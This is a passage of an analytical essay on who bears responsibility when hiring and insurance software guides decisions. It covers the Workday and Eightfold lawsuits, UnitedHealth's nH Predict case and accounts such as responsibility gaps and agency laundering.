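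The rejection at 1:50 a.m. is better evidence because it suggests that no person read the application, but it doesn't show whose rule the computer applied. If an employer had told the software to reject everyone without a particular certificate, the email could have arrived just as quickly.

### Taking part in selection or applying instructions

Lin's ruling does not make every supplier of office software liable for its customers' discrimination. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, she wrote, neither the company that made the spreadsheet nor the email provider that delivers the rejections is the employer's agent. These programs play no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's software, as Mobley describes it, does more than apply criteria "in a rote way", because it recommends some applicants and rejects others.

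This resembles the distinction between using software to apply a rule and using it to discover one. In the spreadsheet example, the employer chose the rule and knows what it is. If a model has learned which combinations of words in a CV indicate a good match, the employer may not know what rule the model is using.

Many real uses fall in between. An employer might require five years' experience managing warehouse staff, and the software might treat years spent running a shop as half as relevant. The employer chose the requirement, but the vendor's model determined who came close to meeting it. A tool that learns from an employer's past choices is harder to classify. Mobley alleges that one Workday product can detect that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. Workday says the product only connects employers to other companies' features. If Mobley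 is right, the prejudice came from the employer, but the vendor's software turned it into a rule and applied it to new applicants.

Workday emphasises that its customers choose which features to switch on and how to configure them. This matters because an employer's settings may cause a disparity that the vendor could not have foreseen. But an employer that switches on Candidate Skills Match has only chosen to use Workday's method of comparing skills, which the employer did not design and may be unable to inspect.

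Lin's test depends on what task the employer delegated, whereas the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision because banks nearly always followed low scores. A court can apply Lin's test without knowing how often employers follow the software, but it can't disregard their behaviour entirely. If an employer reads all 400 applications and ignores the labels, it is hard to see what the employer has delegated.

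### The age claims and the California claims

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let Mobley's age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. It covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Under Lin's definition, this happened if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and the result either reached the employer or was an automatic rejection.

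Workday argued that nobody fitted the definition, because its software "does not recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess" an applicant's likelihood of success. This goes further than the recommendation-only defence by denying that the software gives advice. Lin pointed out that Workday's website advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations" (ML stands for machine learning). She thought a "low" label could count as denying a recommendation even if the software never rejects anyone automatically. She left the parties to work out whether "good" or "fair" would count too.

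She also held that members of the collective did not need to show they would have got the job. They can ask for an order stopping the practice if the software denied them an equal chance to compete and they intend to apply through Workday again. To get damages, they may have to show they were qualified. In the example with 400 applicants, an older applicant could therefore object to the ranking even if the recruiter would have turned her down anyway.

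The May 2025 ruling mainly allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants. Two months later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin extended the collective to people assessed by HiredScore, AI software from a company that Workday had acquired. Workday had objected that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms, but Lin postponed that question.

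The order of 22 June 2026 concerned California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin allowed claims under the act because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs, develops and controls its tools from its California headquarters. She did not think it mattered that some applicants lived outside California. She also rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court had held that an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in activities that the act regulates.

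Lin also allowed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, one of the plaintiffs who had joined Mobley. According to HR Dive, Hughes has asthma and has survived cancer. She alleges that the software can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave, even if an applicant never mentions a diagnosis. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans. She also removed an argument that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same procedures to hire its own staff. She rejected both on procedural grounds because the plaintiffs had added the new material without permission.

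### What the court has still to decide

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. They argued that the case was too expensive and complex for individual lawsuits to be realistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

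Workday now uses the argument that each employer decides for itself both to deny responsibility and to oppose letting applicants sue together. It says the court therefore cannot reach one answer that holds for everyone. The company adds that two companies built the three challenged features and trained them on different data. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that, according to Workday, most of its customers never used Candidate Skills Match. If Lin agrees to break up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but few probably would. Workday might then avoid most of the claims without anyone finding out whether its software discriminates.

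The plaintiffs rely heavily on statistics. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, reports that their experts found disparities of more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women. These figures make chance a very unlikely explanation for the disparity, but they don't measure its size. With a million applicants in each of two groups, for example, success rates of 5% and 4.5% would differ by about 17 standard deviations. The disparity could also have causes other than the software, such as differences in the jobs people applied for.

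The age claims could also fail if job applicants, unlike employees, cannot sue for disparate impact under the age discrimination statute, as two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held. Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal on this point before the case was over, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A hearing on the class action is due in March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether Workday's software had an unlawful effect on anyone.

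### Eightfold and the right to see a score

The other lawsuit does not depend on proving discrimination. In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, another hiring-software company, in a California state court. They allege that the company collects information about applicants from their CVs, LinkedIn profiles, social media and internet activity, and uses it to calculate a "match score" for each one. Employers use these scores to filter candidates, often before anyone has read the application, according to Miller (2026), in *Legal Risks In Relying On AI For Hiring*.

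The plaintiffs argue that this score is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that covers credit bureaus and background-check companies. If they are right, applicants would be entitled to know about the report, see it and dispute mistakes in it. These rights would also make discrimination easier to discover. Most large American employers use AI in hiring, but there has been little litigation. Experts quoted in Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* think one reason is that many applicants do not know about the software.

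Jon Polenberg, a trial lawyer, argues in TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* that the suit would stretch an old law to cover toolmakers. He reasons that a company selling database software does not become a credit bureau when its customers use the software to store personal data. In his view, the law regulates businesses that actively compile and sell reports, whereas Eightfold's software produces a score only when someone activates it. He thinks legislators should write new rules if AI hiring tools need them. He proposes that courts ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled how the system operated.

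These are sensible questions, but the answers may not favour Eightfold. If it collects data from outside the application, analyses them with its own model and sends the employer a score, it has done much of what a background-check company does. Responding to a request does not distinguish it from a credit bureau, which also supplies a report when a lender asks for one. Polenberg's argument would be stronger if Eightfold's software followed the employer's instructions and analysed only the documents that applicants had sent to the employer. The case therefore depends on disputed facts about the product.

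A right to correct a score would help applicants whose records are wrong, but not those whose accurate records the software penalizes. Suppose the software lowers an applicant's score because her record shows a two-year gap in employment. If she was working at the time and the dates are wrong, she could have them corrected. If the dates are right and she was having cancer treatment, there is nothing to correct, and she would need a disability claim like Hughes's. A discrimination suit could change how the software treats gaps for everyone, but it would do little for a person whose only problem is a wrong date.

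### What the vendor and the employer can each find out

A ruling against a vendor need not reduce the employer's liability. Lin quoted the Supreme Court's statement that an employer cannot avoid responsibility by delegating discriminatory programmes to another company. Under *Raines*, the agent answers for its own conduct, so both the agent and the employer can be liable. Miller warns employers that buying from an established vendor will not protect them, and advises them to check whether the contract makes the vendor cover the cost of discrimination claims. Such a clause changes who ultimately pays, but applicants keep their right to sue the employer.

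The employer and the vendor can detect different things. In the example with 400 applicants, a subtler bias might put 8 of the 100 older applicants and 32 of the 300 younger ones in the top 40. The gap between these rates, 8% and about 11%, is less than one standard deviation, so an employer looking only at this job could not distinguish it from chance. If the same pattern held across 100 similar openings, the gap would be nearly 8 standard deviations. A vendor with thousands of customers is much better placed to gather that many cases, and it can also test the model directly on altered CVs.

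But a vendor's pooled figures can be misleading. If older people apply more often for jobs with very few openings, their overall success rate will be lower even if every employer and tool treats them fairly. The employer knows what the job required, which applications its recruiters read, what they did with the labels and how the people it hired performed. It may also have information that the vendor cannot freely use. Workday's contracts bar the company from looking at applicants' confidential data without a court order, and Lin expected that the parties might have to estimate ages from details such as graduation years.

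A proper check for bias would need information from both the software vendor and the company using its software. Neither has much reason to look for a disparity if it expects the other to be held responsible. Making both liable would remove that excuse, but it might also make them reluctant to write down what they find.

Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. But in June 2026, according to Law360, a judge ruled that Workday did not have to give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protected it. The privilege has a legitimate purpose, since companies might test less if they had to give every result to their opponents. It also means that applicants may have to prove a disparity with less information than the vendor has. An employer has more leverage than applicants do, because it can refuse to buy the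 software unless the vendor shares its audit results and helps test the tool on the employer's own applicants.

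## Length-of-stay predictions in US health insurance

The insurer UnitedHealth says a physician always makes the decision to stop paying for a patient's stay in a nursing facility. Patients and their families are suing because they believe that software called nH Predict makes that decision in practice. No court has ruled yet on whether it does.

The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. After a hospital stay, Medicare pays for a skilled nursing facility only while the patient needs daily nursing or rehabilitation that she cannot practically get elsewhere. naviHealth has reviewed nursing facility stays for UnitedHealth since July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought naviHealth in 2020.

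### What the software predicts

According to the families' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million other patients. In Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the company lists similar inputs, namely cognition, mobility and the ability to do daily activities.

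In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says the software estimates how much function a patient may regain, how much therapy she will get, how many days she will stay, what help she will need afterwards, and how likely she is to return to hospital.

The main users are care coordinators, who are nurses, physiotherapists and other licensed professionals. About 1,500 of them handle continuing stays. A predicted discharge date helps them order safety equipment and arrange home care before the patient goes home.

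Coordinators also use the prediction to help choose a date to review whether a patient still qualifies. On that date, a coordinator collects the facility's records and either authorises more days or refers the case to a medical director. Only the medical directors, about 122 physicians, can deny care, and UnitedHealth says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The company also says that coordinators stopped using the software for admission requests in May 2023, so the software's acknowledged role is now limited to stays that have already begun.

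UnitedHealth and naviHealth both call the tool "a guide", and a spokesperson said that "coverage decisions are only made by medical directors" (Hilton, 2025, *Minnesota judge*). On this account, the software affects when someone looks at a case, but a physician decides the result.

### The reported 1% target

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealth covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Another plaintiff, Carol Clemens, says she lost coverage after 10 days although her doctor had prescribed a month of therapy. At the time she could speak only a few words and could not walk unaided, and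 her appeal failed.

The complaint attributes these decisions to nH Predict. But a strict physician who had never seen a prediction might also have ended coverage after 10 or 19 days, so the short stays alone are weak evidence that the software influenced the decisions.

In November 2023, Ross and Herman reported in STAT that, according to internal documents, managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. The complaint repeats this and alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who deviated. UnitedHealth calls the lawsuit's allegations unfounded.

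If the report is accurate, the target left coordinators very little room for judgement. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, so a coordinator who had to meet the target for each patient would in effect have to end the stay on the predicted day.

The target may instead have applied to averages, and then the size of the group matters a great deal. Suppose that nH Predict is right on average, but that the stays patients need vary around its 20-day predictions with a standard deviation of 8 days. A coordinator with 50 such patients who approved exactly the stay each one needed would come within 1% of the predicted average only about one time in seven, because a few slow recoveries could make her miss it. To hit the target regularly, she would have to let it influence how long people stay. Across 40,000 patients the variations would almost cancel out, and the company could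 meet the same target without shortening anyone's stay. Public accounts of the target do not make clear which version the managers used.

A target applied to individuals or small caseloads can turn advice into an instruction without any change to the software. The screen still shows 20 days, and the policy still lets the coordinator use her clinical judgement, but she now has to explain every departure from the prediction to the person who writes her performance review. A bail judge who overrules advice to jail someone risks blame if the release goes badly, whereas a coordinator under a strict target is penalised for departing from the prediction even if she was right.

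UnitedHealth's main answer is that coordinators cannot deny care, but they determine which cases reach a physician, so pressure on them can still cause harm. Suppose that 1,000 patients reach their review date. Without a target, coordinators authorise more days for 700 and refer 300 to physicians, who deny half of them, or 150. With a target, coordinators refer another 300 patients whom they would otherwise have kept in care. These patients have stronger cases for continued care, so the physicians deny only one in five, or 60. Total denials rise by 40%, to 210, although physicians make every denial, perhaps without ever seeing a prediction.

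Insurers have reasons to limit stays. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*, their trade group points to wasteful spending after hospital treatment, citing an estimate that the government's own Medicare programme paid rehabilitation hospitals $5.7 billion in 2013 for care that was not reasonable and necessary. If some coordinators extend stays too readily, their employer could correct that by checking a sample of their files against Medicare's criteria. Using the software's predictions as the standard instead rewards coordinators for agreeing with the software even when it is wrong.

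### The claimed 90% error rate

The most widely repeated claim in the case is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The complaint bases this figure on its allegation that patients win more than 90% of their appeals. It also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

Together, these two figures provide very little information about the software. Of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180, leaving the other 99,800 unexamined. Even if every appeal reached the right result, the number of wrong denials could be anything from 180 to 99,980. The patients who appeal are also unlikely to be typical, since people with strong cases or determined relatives have more reason to try.

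The figures are also poorly supported. The complaint makes the 90% allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for what they believe but do not know directly. The 0.2% comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage plans. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage patients appealed about 12% of denied requests for prior authorisation (approval before treatment) in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals.

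HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, gives better data on one kind of decision. It covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024 at 19 insurers. Scaled to 100,000 denials, the two sets of figures compare as follows:

| | The complaint's figures | Nursing facility admissions, June 2024 |
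|---|---|---|
| Denials | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Appealed | 200 | 18,000 |
| Reversed | 180 | 17,100 |
| Never appealed | 99,800 | 82,000 |
| Lowest possible share of wrong denials | 0.18% | 17.1% |

The federal figures are more damaging to insurers than the widely cited 90% figure. If the reversals were correct, at least one denial in six was wrong, even assuming that every unchallenged denial was right. The reversal rate was 97% for requests that naviHealth had handled.

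These numbers still do not measure nH Predict, because they concern admissions, and UnitedHealth says coordinators had stopped using the software for admissions a year earlier. Reversal rates also vary widely by kind of care, and Healthcare Dive gives 36% for long-term care hospitals, 43% for rehabilitation hospitals and 95% for nursing facilities. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of appealed nursing facility denials, a rate so high that the company may concede whenever a patient objects. If so, a reversal would be weaker evidence of an error, though the company's readiness to concede would hardly justify the original denial.

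A more basic problem with the 90% figure is that NH Predict predicts a number of days, while an appeal concerns the insurer's decision to stop paying. A physician may wrongly end coverage for a patient whose stay the software predicted correctly, or approve extra days for someone whose stay it badly underestimated.

A sound estimate would start from a random sample of patients, including those who never appealed and those whose care the insurer extended. Independent clinicians who had seen neither the prediction nor the insurer's decision would judge when each patient stopped meeting Medicare's criteria. Researchers could then compare that date with the predicted one to measure the software's error, and with the date coverage ended to see how many errors the staff had corrected or added. A random sample of 400 denials would be enough to estimate the share that were wrong to within about 5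 percentage points.

Checking predictions against actual discharge dates would not be enough. If the insurer stops paying on the predicted day, many patients will leave around then because they cannot afford to stay, and the prediction will look accurate even if they needed two more weeks. Strictly enforcing a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length would therefore make any software look excellent by this measure.

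A Senate inquiry may provide some of the missing numbers. In July 2026 two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked UnitedHealth how many notices ending coverage it had sent to nursing facility patients, how many patients had appealed, and how many had won. They also asked how many of the patients who won had received another notice, and how soon. The complaint alleges that the company requests new medical records immediately after a successful appeal and starts the denial process again. If so, one patient can account for several denials and several reversals. UnitedHealth's answers would replace the borrowed 0.2% with a real appeal rate, but they would not show whether the denials that patients never appealed were correct.

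### How the company's promise became the claim

Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the lawsuit in February 2025. The Medicare Act overrides many state-law claims, and he would have had to interpret Medicare's rules to decide whether a patient had been entitled to more care. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract to proceed.

The claims survived because UnitedHealth's coverage documents promise that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on members' care. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), Tunheim reasoned that a court could compare this promise with the company's conduct without deciding what Medicare covers. He later confirmed that the claims are limited to breaches of those documents.

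The second premise of the recommendation-only defence, that a person can reject the output, usually describes what staff are free to do. Here the insurer made a similar statement a contractual obligation. UnitedHealth met that obligation if nH Predict only guided people who made the decisions themselves, but if the tool replaced them, the company breached the assurance that was supposed to protect it.

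This makes the claim narrower and easier to prove than a claim of bad medicine. The families do not have to show that any particular patient needed another week in the facility. But UnitedHealth could win even if many denials were medically wrong, as long as its staff made them. The term "Clinical Services Staff" is also open to dispute. It seems to include coordinators, so a target that took away their discretion could count as a breach even if physicians signed every denial. UnitedHealth can answer that coordinators and physicians did act on each case, and that the documents do not promise that staff will work without performance targets.

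The families apply the same logic to damages. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave to Amend Pleading* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review process that the company had promised. UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The families objected that it had raised this defence far too late. On 1 September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth plead the defence, without deciding whether it would succeed, and gave the families until 14 October to name their experts.

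### Looking for the actual role in internal records

A patient's file is unlikely to show how much the software influenced the decision to end coverage. Whether the physician had studied the case for an hour or followed the predicted date, the file would contain a notice ending coverage and a physician's decision. The complaint also alleges that employees refuse to give patients their nH Predict reports, saying the information is proprietary.

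Public statistics do not settle the matter either. Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues (2026), in *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, cite a 2024 Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The timing fits the plaintiffs' case, since naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth's plans in 2019. But the Senate's data also covered rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict.

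According to the Senate subcommittee's letter, UnitedHealth's denial rate for nursing facility admissions alone was 12.6% in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024. If the software had been causing these denials, the rate would probably have fallen after coordinators stopped using it for admissions in 2023. The software may never have had much effect on these decisions, or staff may have kept applying the standards they learned while using it. The denial rate can't show which explanation is right, but training materials and performance reviews might.

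In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to disclose many such records:

| Subject | What UnitedHealth must disclose | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of stays | Policies and training for nursing facilities since January 2017 | Records on facilities where it does not use nH Predict |
| The software | Its purpose, how it works, who developed it, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions | The underlying data, rules, source code and medical guidelines |
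| Staff | Performance, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Money | Savings that it expected from naviHealth in this kind of care | Its general revenue and profits |
| Oversight | Its AI review board's work on nH Predict, and government investigations | Internal investigations into its use of other algorithms |

UnitedHealth had resisted handing over the coordinators' performance measures, arguing that these could not show how medical directors reached their decisions, but Elkins found the coordinators' records "directly relevant". The hypothetical example of 1,000 patients illustrates why, because pressure on coordinators leads to 60 more denials even though the physicians' standards stay the same.

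She also ordered records from before July 2019, when UnitedHealth's plans did not yet use nH Predict, which let the families compare the same insurer with and without the software. If coverage began to end close to the predicted dates only after managers introduced a target, that would be strong evidence that the target changed decisions. If the pattern existed before the target, or if coordinators who often exceeded the predictions still got good reviews, the families' case would be much weaker. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* reports that the company received an extra month to produce the material.

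Elkins left open whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. Because she let the company withhold the data and rules behind the tool, the families may struggle to test its accuracy. They can win a contract claim about who made the coverage decisions without proving how often the tool is wrong, so the case could end without anyone establishing its error rate.

### Medicare's rule and a Californian law

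Since 2024, federal regulations have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances. A physician or another qualified professional must review a denial before the insurer issues it. In guidance from February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare explained that insurers may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. They must first reassess the patient's condition.

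California's Physicians Make Decisions Act took effect in January 2025, and ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* lists it among efforts to curb AI-driven denials. Under the act, only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. An insurer's software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients or replace a health professional's decision. The act probably would not have helped someone like Lokken even in California, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans.

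Neither rule expressly limits performance targets. Medicare's comes closest, because an insurer would break it by ending coverage on the predicted day for patients who still qualified, whatever the staff's motives. But a regulator would have to prove this patient by patient or obtain the internal records that the families have spent years seeking. An insurer could meet the procedural requirements by having a coordinator collect new records on the review date and a physician sign the denial, while managers still judged the coordinator by how closely her patients' stays matched the software's predictions.

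California's ban on supplanting a professional's decision is broader in principle. Arguably, a strict enough target supplants the coordinator's judgement even though a person still enters the result. The insurer would reply that the law protects the physician's decision to deny care, and that its physicians have no such target. In *Lokken*, UnitedHealth has agreed to produce documents showing that it did not pay medical directors according to how many requests they approved or denied.

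A rule could forbid insurers to evaluate staff by how closely their decisions match an algorithm's predictions. It could also require insurers to report how often coverage ends on or near the predicted day, which would let regulators notice if an insurer was secretly using the prediction as a target. Managers could still assess whether coordinators had applied Medicare's criteria correctly.

In their letter, the senators ask UnitedHealth whether its policy still prohibits AI from making final denials, and what it has done since October 2025 to keep predictive technology from "unduly influencing the work of human clinicians". A company whose staff worked under a 1% target could truthfully answer yes to the first question, but it would have to mention the target to answer the second honestly.

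## Who is responsible when a person follows a system's advice

An insurer that pressures its staff to follow a prediction can still truthfully say that the staff made the decision. Whether the staff also deserve the blame depends on what makes a person responsible. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) explains that philosophers since Aristotle have usually held people responsible only if they acted freely and understood what they were doing.

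Both conditions, control and knowledge, come in degrees. A bank clerk who opens a safe at gunpoint has some control, but very little. Ignorance excuses people only if they had no duty to find out. A surgeon who skipped the patient's allergy list can't use her ignorance of the allergy as an excuse.

### One refused claim

Suppose a town council pays a housing allowance to people on low incomes. A vendor supplies software that reads claimants' bank records and recommends granting or refusing each claim. Ruth, the only officer on the scheme, handles 60 claims a day, or 12,000 a year, so she has eight minutes for each. Her screen shows the recommendation and the claimant's total income. She can open the claimant's full bank records, but reading them takes 25 minutes.

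Daniel's sister sends him £400 a month for their mother's care home, and he passes all of it on. The software counts the money as his income and recommends refusal. Ruth agrees, and Daniel loses his flat.

About 400 claims a year involve money from relatives, and the software wrongly recommends refusing a quarter of them. The vendor found this error in testing and mentioned it in an appendix to a long manual. The council's managers received the manual but never read the appendix, and nobody told Ruth about the error.

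Ruth had the power to reject the recommendation. But the software recommends about 24 refusals a day, and reading the records for all of them would take ten hours. She could have checked any one of these claims, but not all of them, and nothing on the screen marked Daniel's as unusual. She could have checked six a day and still had about six minutes for each of her other claims, so she was at fault for never checking any. It is less clear that she is to blame for Daniel's eviction, since his claim would have had only a one in four chance of being among the six.

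If Daniel had written on the first page of his form that the £400 was for his mother's care, Ruth would have had a reason to open his records, and she could have found 25 minutes for one claim. She would then clearly be responsible for the refusal, even though the software, the vendor and the council had behaved exactly as before.

The council's managers did not control what happened to any single claim, but they set Ruth's caseload. *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) discusses a similar point about drunk drivers. A driver may have no control of the car when it crashes, but we hold him responsible because he chose to drink beforehand. The managers' ignorance is also a poor excuse, because the test results were in their own manual. Fully checking all 400 claims that involved money from relatives would have taken about 21 working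 days a year and could have prevented up to 100 wrong refusals.

The vendor knew the most, having measured the error, and could have put a warning on Ruth's screen. It did not know about Daniel in particular, but that is little excuse. A company that sells tinned food knowing that some tins are contaminated is responsible for the illnesses, even though it cannot predict who will fall ill. The vendor has a better excuse for the part of the problem that came from Ruth's caseload, which it did not set and may not have known about.

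### The last free decision

Many people would still say that Ruth is responsible because she made the final decision freely. This view is plausible in other cases. If a shop sells a kitchen knife and the buyer stabs someone, we blame the buyer. Blaming the shop instead would treat the buyer as if he could not choose.

Courts have taken a similar approach to lawyers who used AI. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) describes an American lawyer who relied on AI tools and filed documents containing false information in October 2024. A judge recommended a $15,000 fine. The recommendation seems fair, because checking a document before filing it is part of a lawyer's job.

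But the buyer of the knife knew what he was doing. A waiter who unknowingly serves wine that someone else has poisoned freely performs the last act before the guest dies, but nobody would call him the murderer. The person who makes the last free decision bears most of the responsibility only if they are also well informed. Ruth knew that software makes mistakes, so she knew more than the waiter, but much less than the buyer of the knife.

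The view also assumes that the decision happened at the end. Bellenguez and colleagues describe a scheme that divides decisions into three parts. Someone turns a problem into a definite question, someone or something analyses the data and produces possible answers, and someone picks one. In Daniel's case, the council turned "who needs help with rent?" into "whose recorded income is below the limit?", and the software worked out his income. Ruth did only the last part, when the mistake was already in the figure on her screen.

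### What we expect of human advisers

Suppose the council had no software and paid an accountant, Martin, to read the bank records. He sees £400 arriving in Daniel's account each month, fails to notice it leaving again, and advises refusal, and Ruth signs. Few people would say that Martin bears no responsibility because he only advised. He knew the council had hired him so that Ruth would not have to read the records herself.

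The law holds many professional advisers responsible for careless advice, even when someone else makes the final decision. A radiologist who carelessly misses a tumour can be liable although another doctor chose the treatment. In *Jones v Kaney* (2011), the UK Supreme Court allowed clients to sue their own expert witnesses for negligence, although experts do not decide cases.

The leading English case on careless advice, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), gives vendors a possible defence. An advertising agency asked a bank whether a client was creditworthy, relied on the favourable answer and lost money. The House of Lords held that an adviser can owe a duty of care to someone who reasonably relies on the advice, but the bank won because it had given its answer "without responsibility". A vendor's statement that its software is only a guide is a similar disclaimer. It may protect the vendor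 against a council that accepted those terms, but not necessarily against Daniel, who never accepted them.

The vendor could reply that Daniel was not its client. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to an investor who had relied on the audited accounts when buying its shares. But the auditors had not prepared their report to help people choose investments, whereas the vendor built its software to assess people like Daniel. That purpose is a good moral reason to expect the vendor to take care, whatever a court would decide.

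The comparison with Martin fails in some respects. Martin was careless with Daniel's records, but software cannot be careless, so we have to ask whether the people who designed, tested and sold it were. A wrong recommendation does not prove that they were, because even a vendor that tests thoroughly and warns clearly will sell a product that gets some claims wrong. In this respect the vendor is more like the author of a handbook than an accountant who has studied one person's file.

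Other differences count against the vendor. If Ruth doubted Martin's advice, she could ask him to look again, and he might spot the outgoing payments, but the software would give her the same answer every time. Martin's mistake also affected one claim, while the vendor's error affects about 100 a year in this town alone.

The comparison depends most on whether the vendor expected people to rely on the output. If the vendor had sold the software to sort post, and the council had decided to use it to refuse claims, the vendor would bear little responsibility. Some specialists accept responsibility for the uses they can foresee. Bellenguez and colleagues quote one who says that analysts may not be liable for their clients' decisions but are still "responsible for many (avoidable) consequences".

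### Gap, crumple zone, laundering and many hands

Writers on AI have proposed several accounts of how responsibility goes wrong when software is involved, and they give different answers about Daniel.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias started the debate about responsibility gaps in 2004. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) summarise his argument in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*. If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its makers and users cannot predict its behaviour or control each of its actions, so there may be nobody it is right to blame when it causes harm.

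Daniel's case as described leaves no gap in responsibility, because the vendor had measured the fault. But suppose the software retrains itself every month on new claims and in March begins to count relatives' money as income. Although nobody could have predicted that particular change, the vendor and the council could have predicted that a system that keeps changing would sometimes get worse, so they are to blame if nobody was monitoring it. On this reading, the gap covers only the refusals made before good monitoring would have caught the error.

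Some philosophers deny that there are responsibility gaps, arguing that we can always trace responsibility back to whoever chose to use the system. Mainz and colleagues find it puzzling that so many people accept that gaps are possible if this is true. That reply is weak, since a common belief can be false. A better reply is that choosing to use a system is different from making each of its decisions. The council might have been right to adopt the software after careful tests, and errors that nobody could have foreseen would still have harmed a few claimants.

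One way to deal with such cases is to accept responsibility in advance, as some makers of self-driving cars have done for accidents. The council could promise to compensate every claimant it wrongly refuses, whoever is at fault. Daniel would then get his money without anyone having to decide who was to blame.

Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone raises the opposite worry, that a person with little control will absorb the blame and so protect the organisation behind the system, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Ruth would be an example if the council disciplined her for Daniel's eviction and left her caseload unchanged. The blame would then fall on the wrong person even though several people deserve it, whereas on the gap account nobody would deserve it.

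Not everyone at the end of a process is a crumple zone. If Ruth had ignored the note on Daniel's form, she would deserve some of the blame, even if her employer also had selfish reasons for blaming her. Detroit's police chief blamed the lead detective for Porcha Woodruff's arrest, and the detective did have a chance to investigate further before she asked for a warrant.

In *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020) call it agency laundering when an organisation distances itself from a morally suspect action by attributing the decision to an algorithm. One of their examples is IMPACT, a system that scored teachers in Washington, D.C., partly on their pupils' test results. The school district fired teachers with roughly the lowest 2% of scores in 2010 and the lowest 5% in 2011. The American Statistical Association has warned that studies attribute only about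 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores to teachers.

The school officials chose the measure and the cut-off. An official who told a teacher that she had lost her job because of her score would be leaving out those choices. In their later book *Algorithms and Autonomy*, Rubel and colleagues also discuss laundering in connection with Facebook's advertising and Uber's management of drivers.

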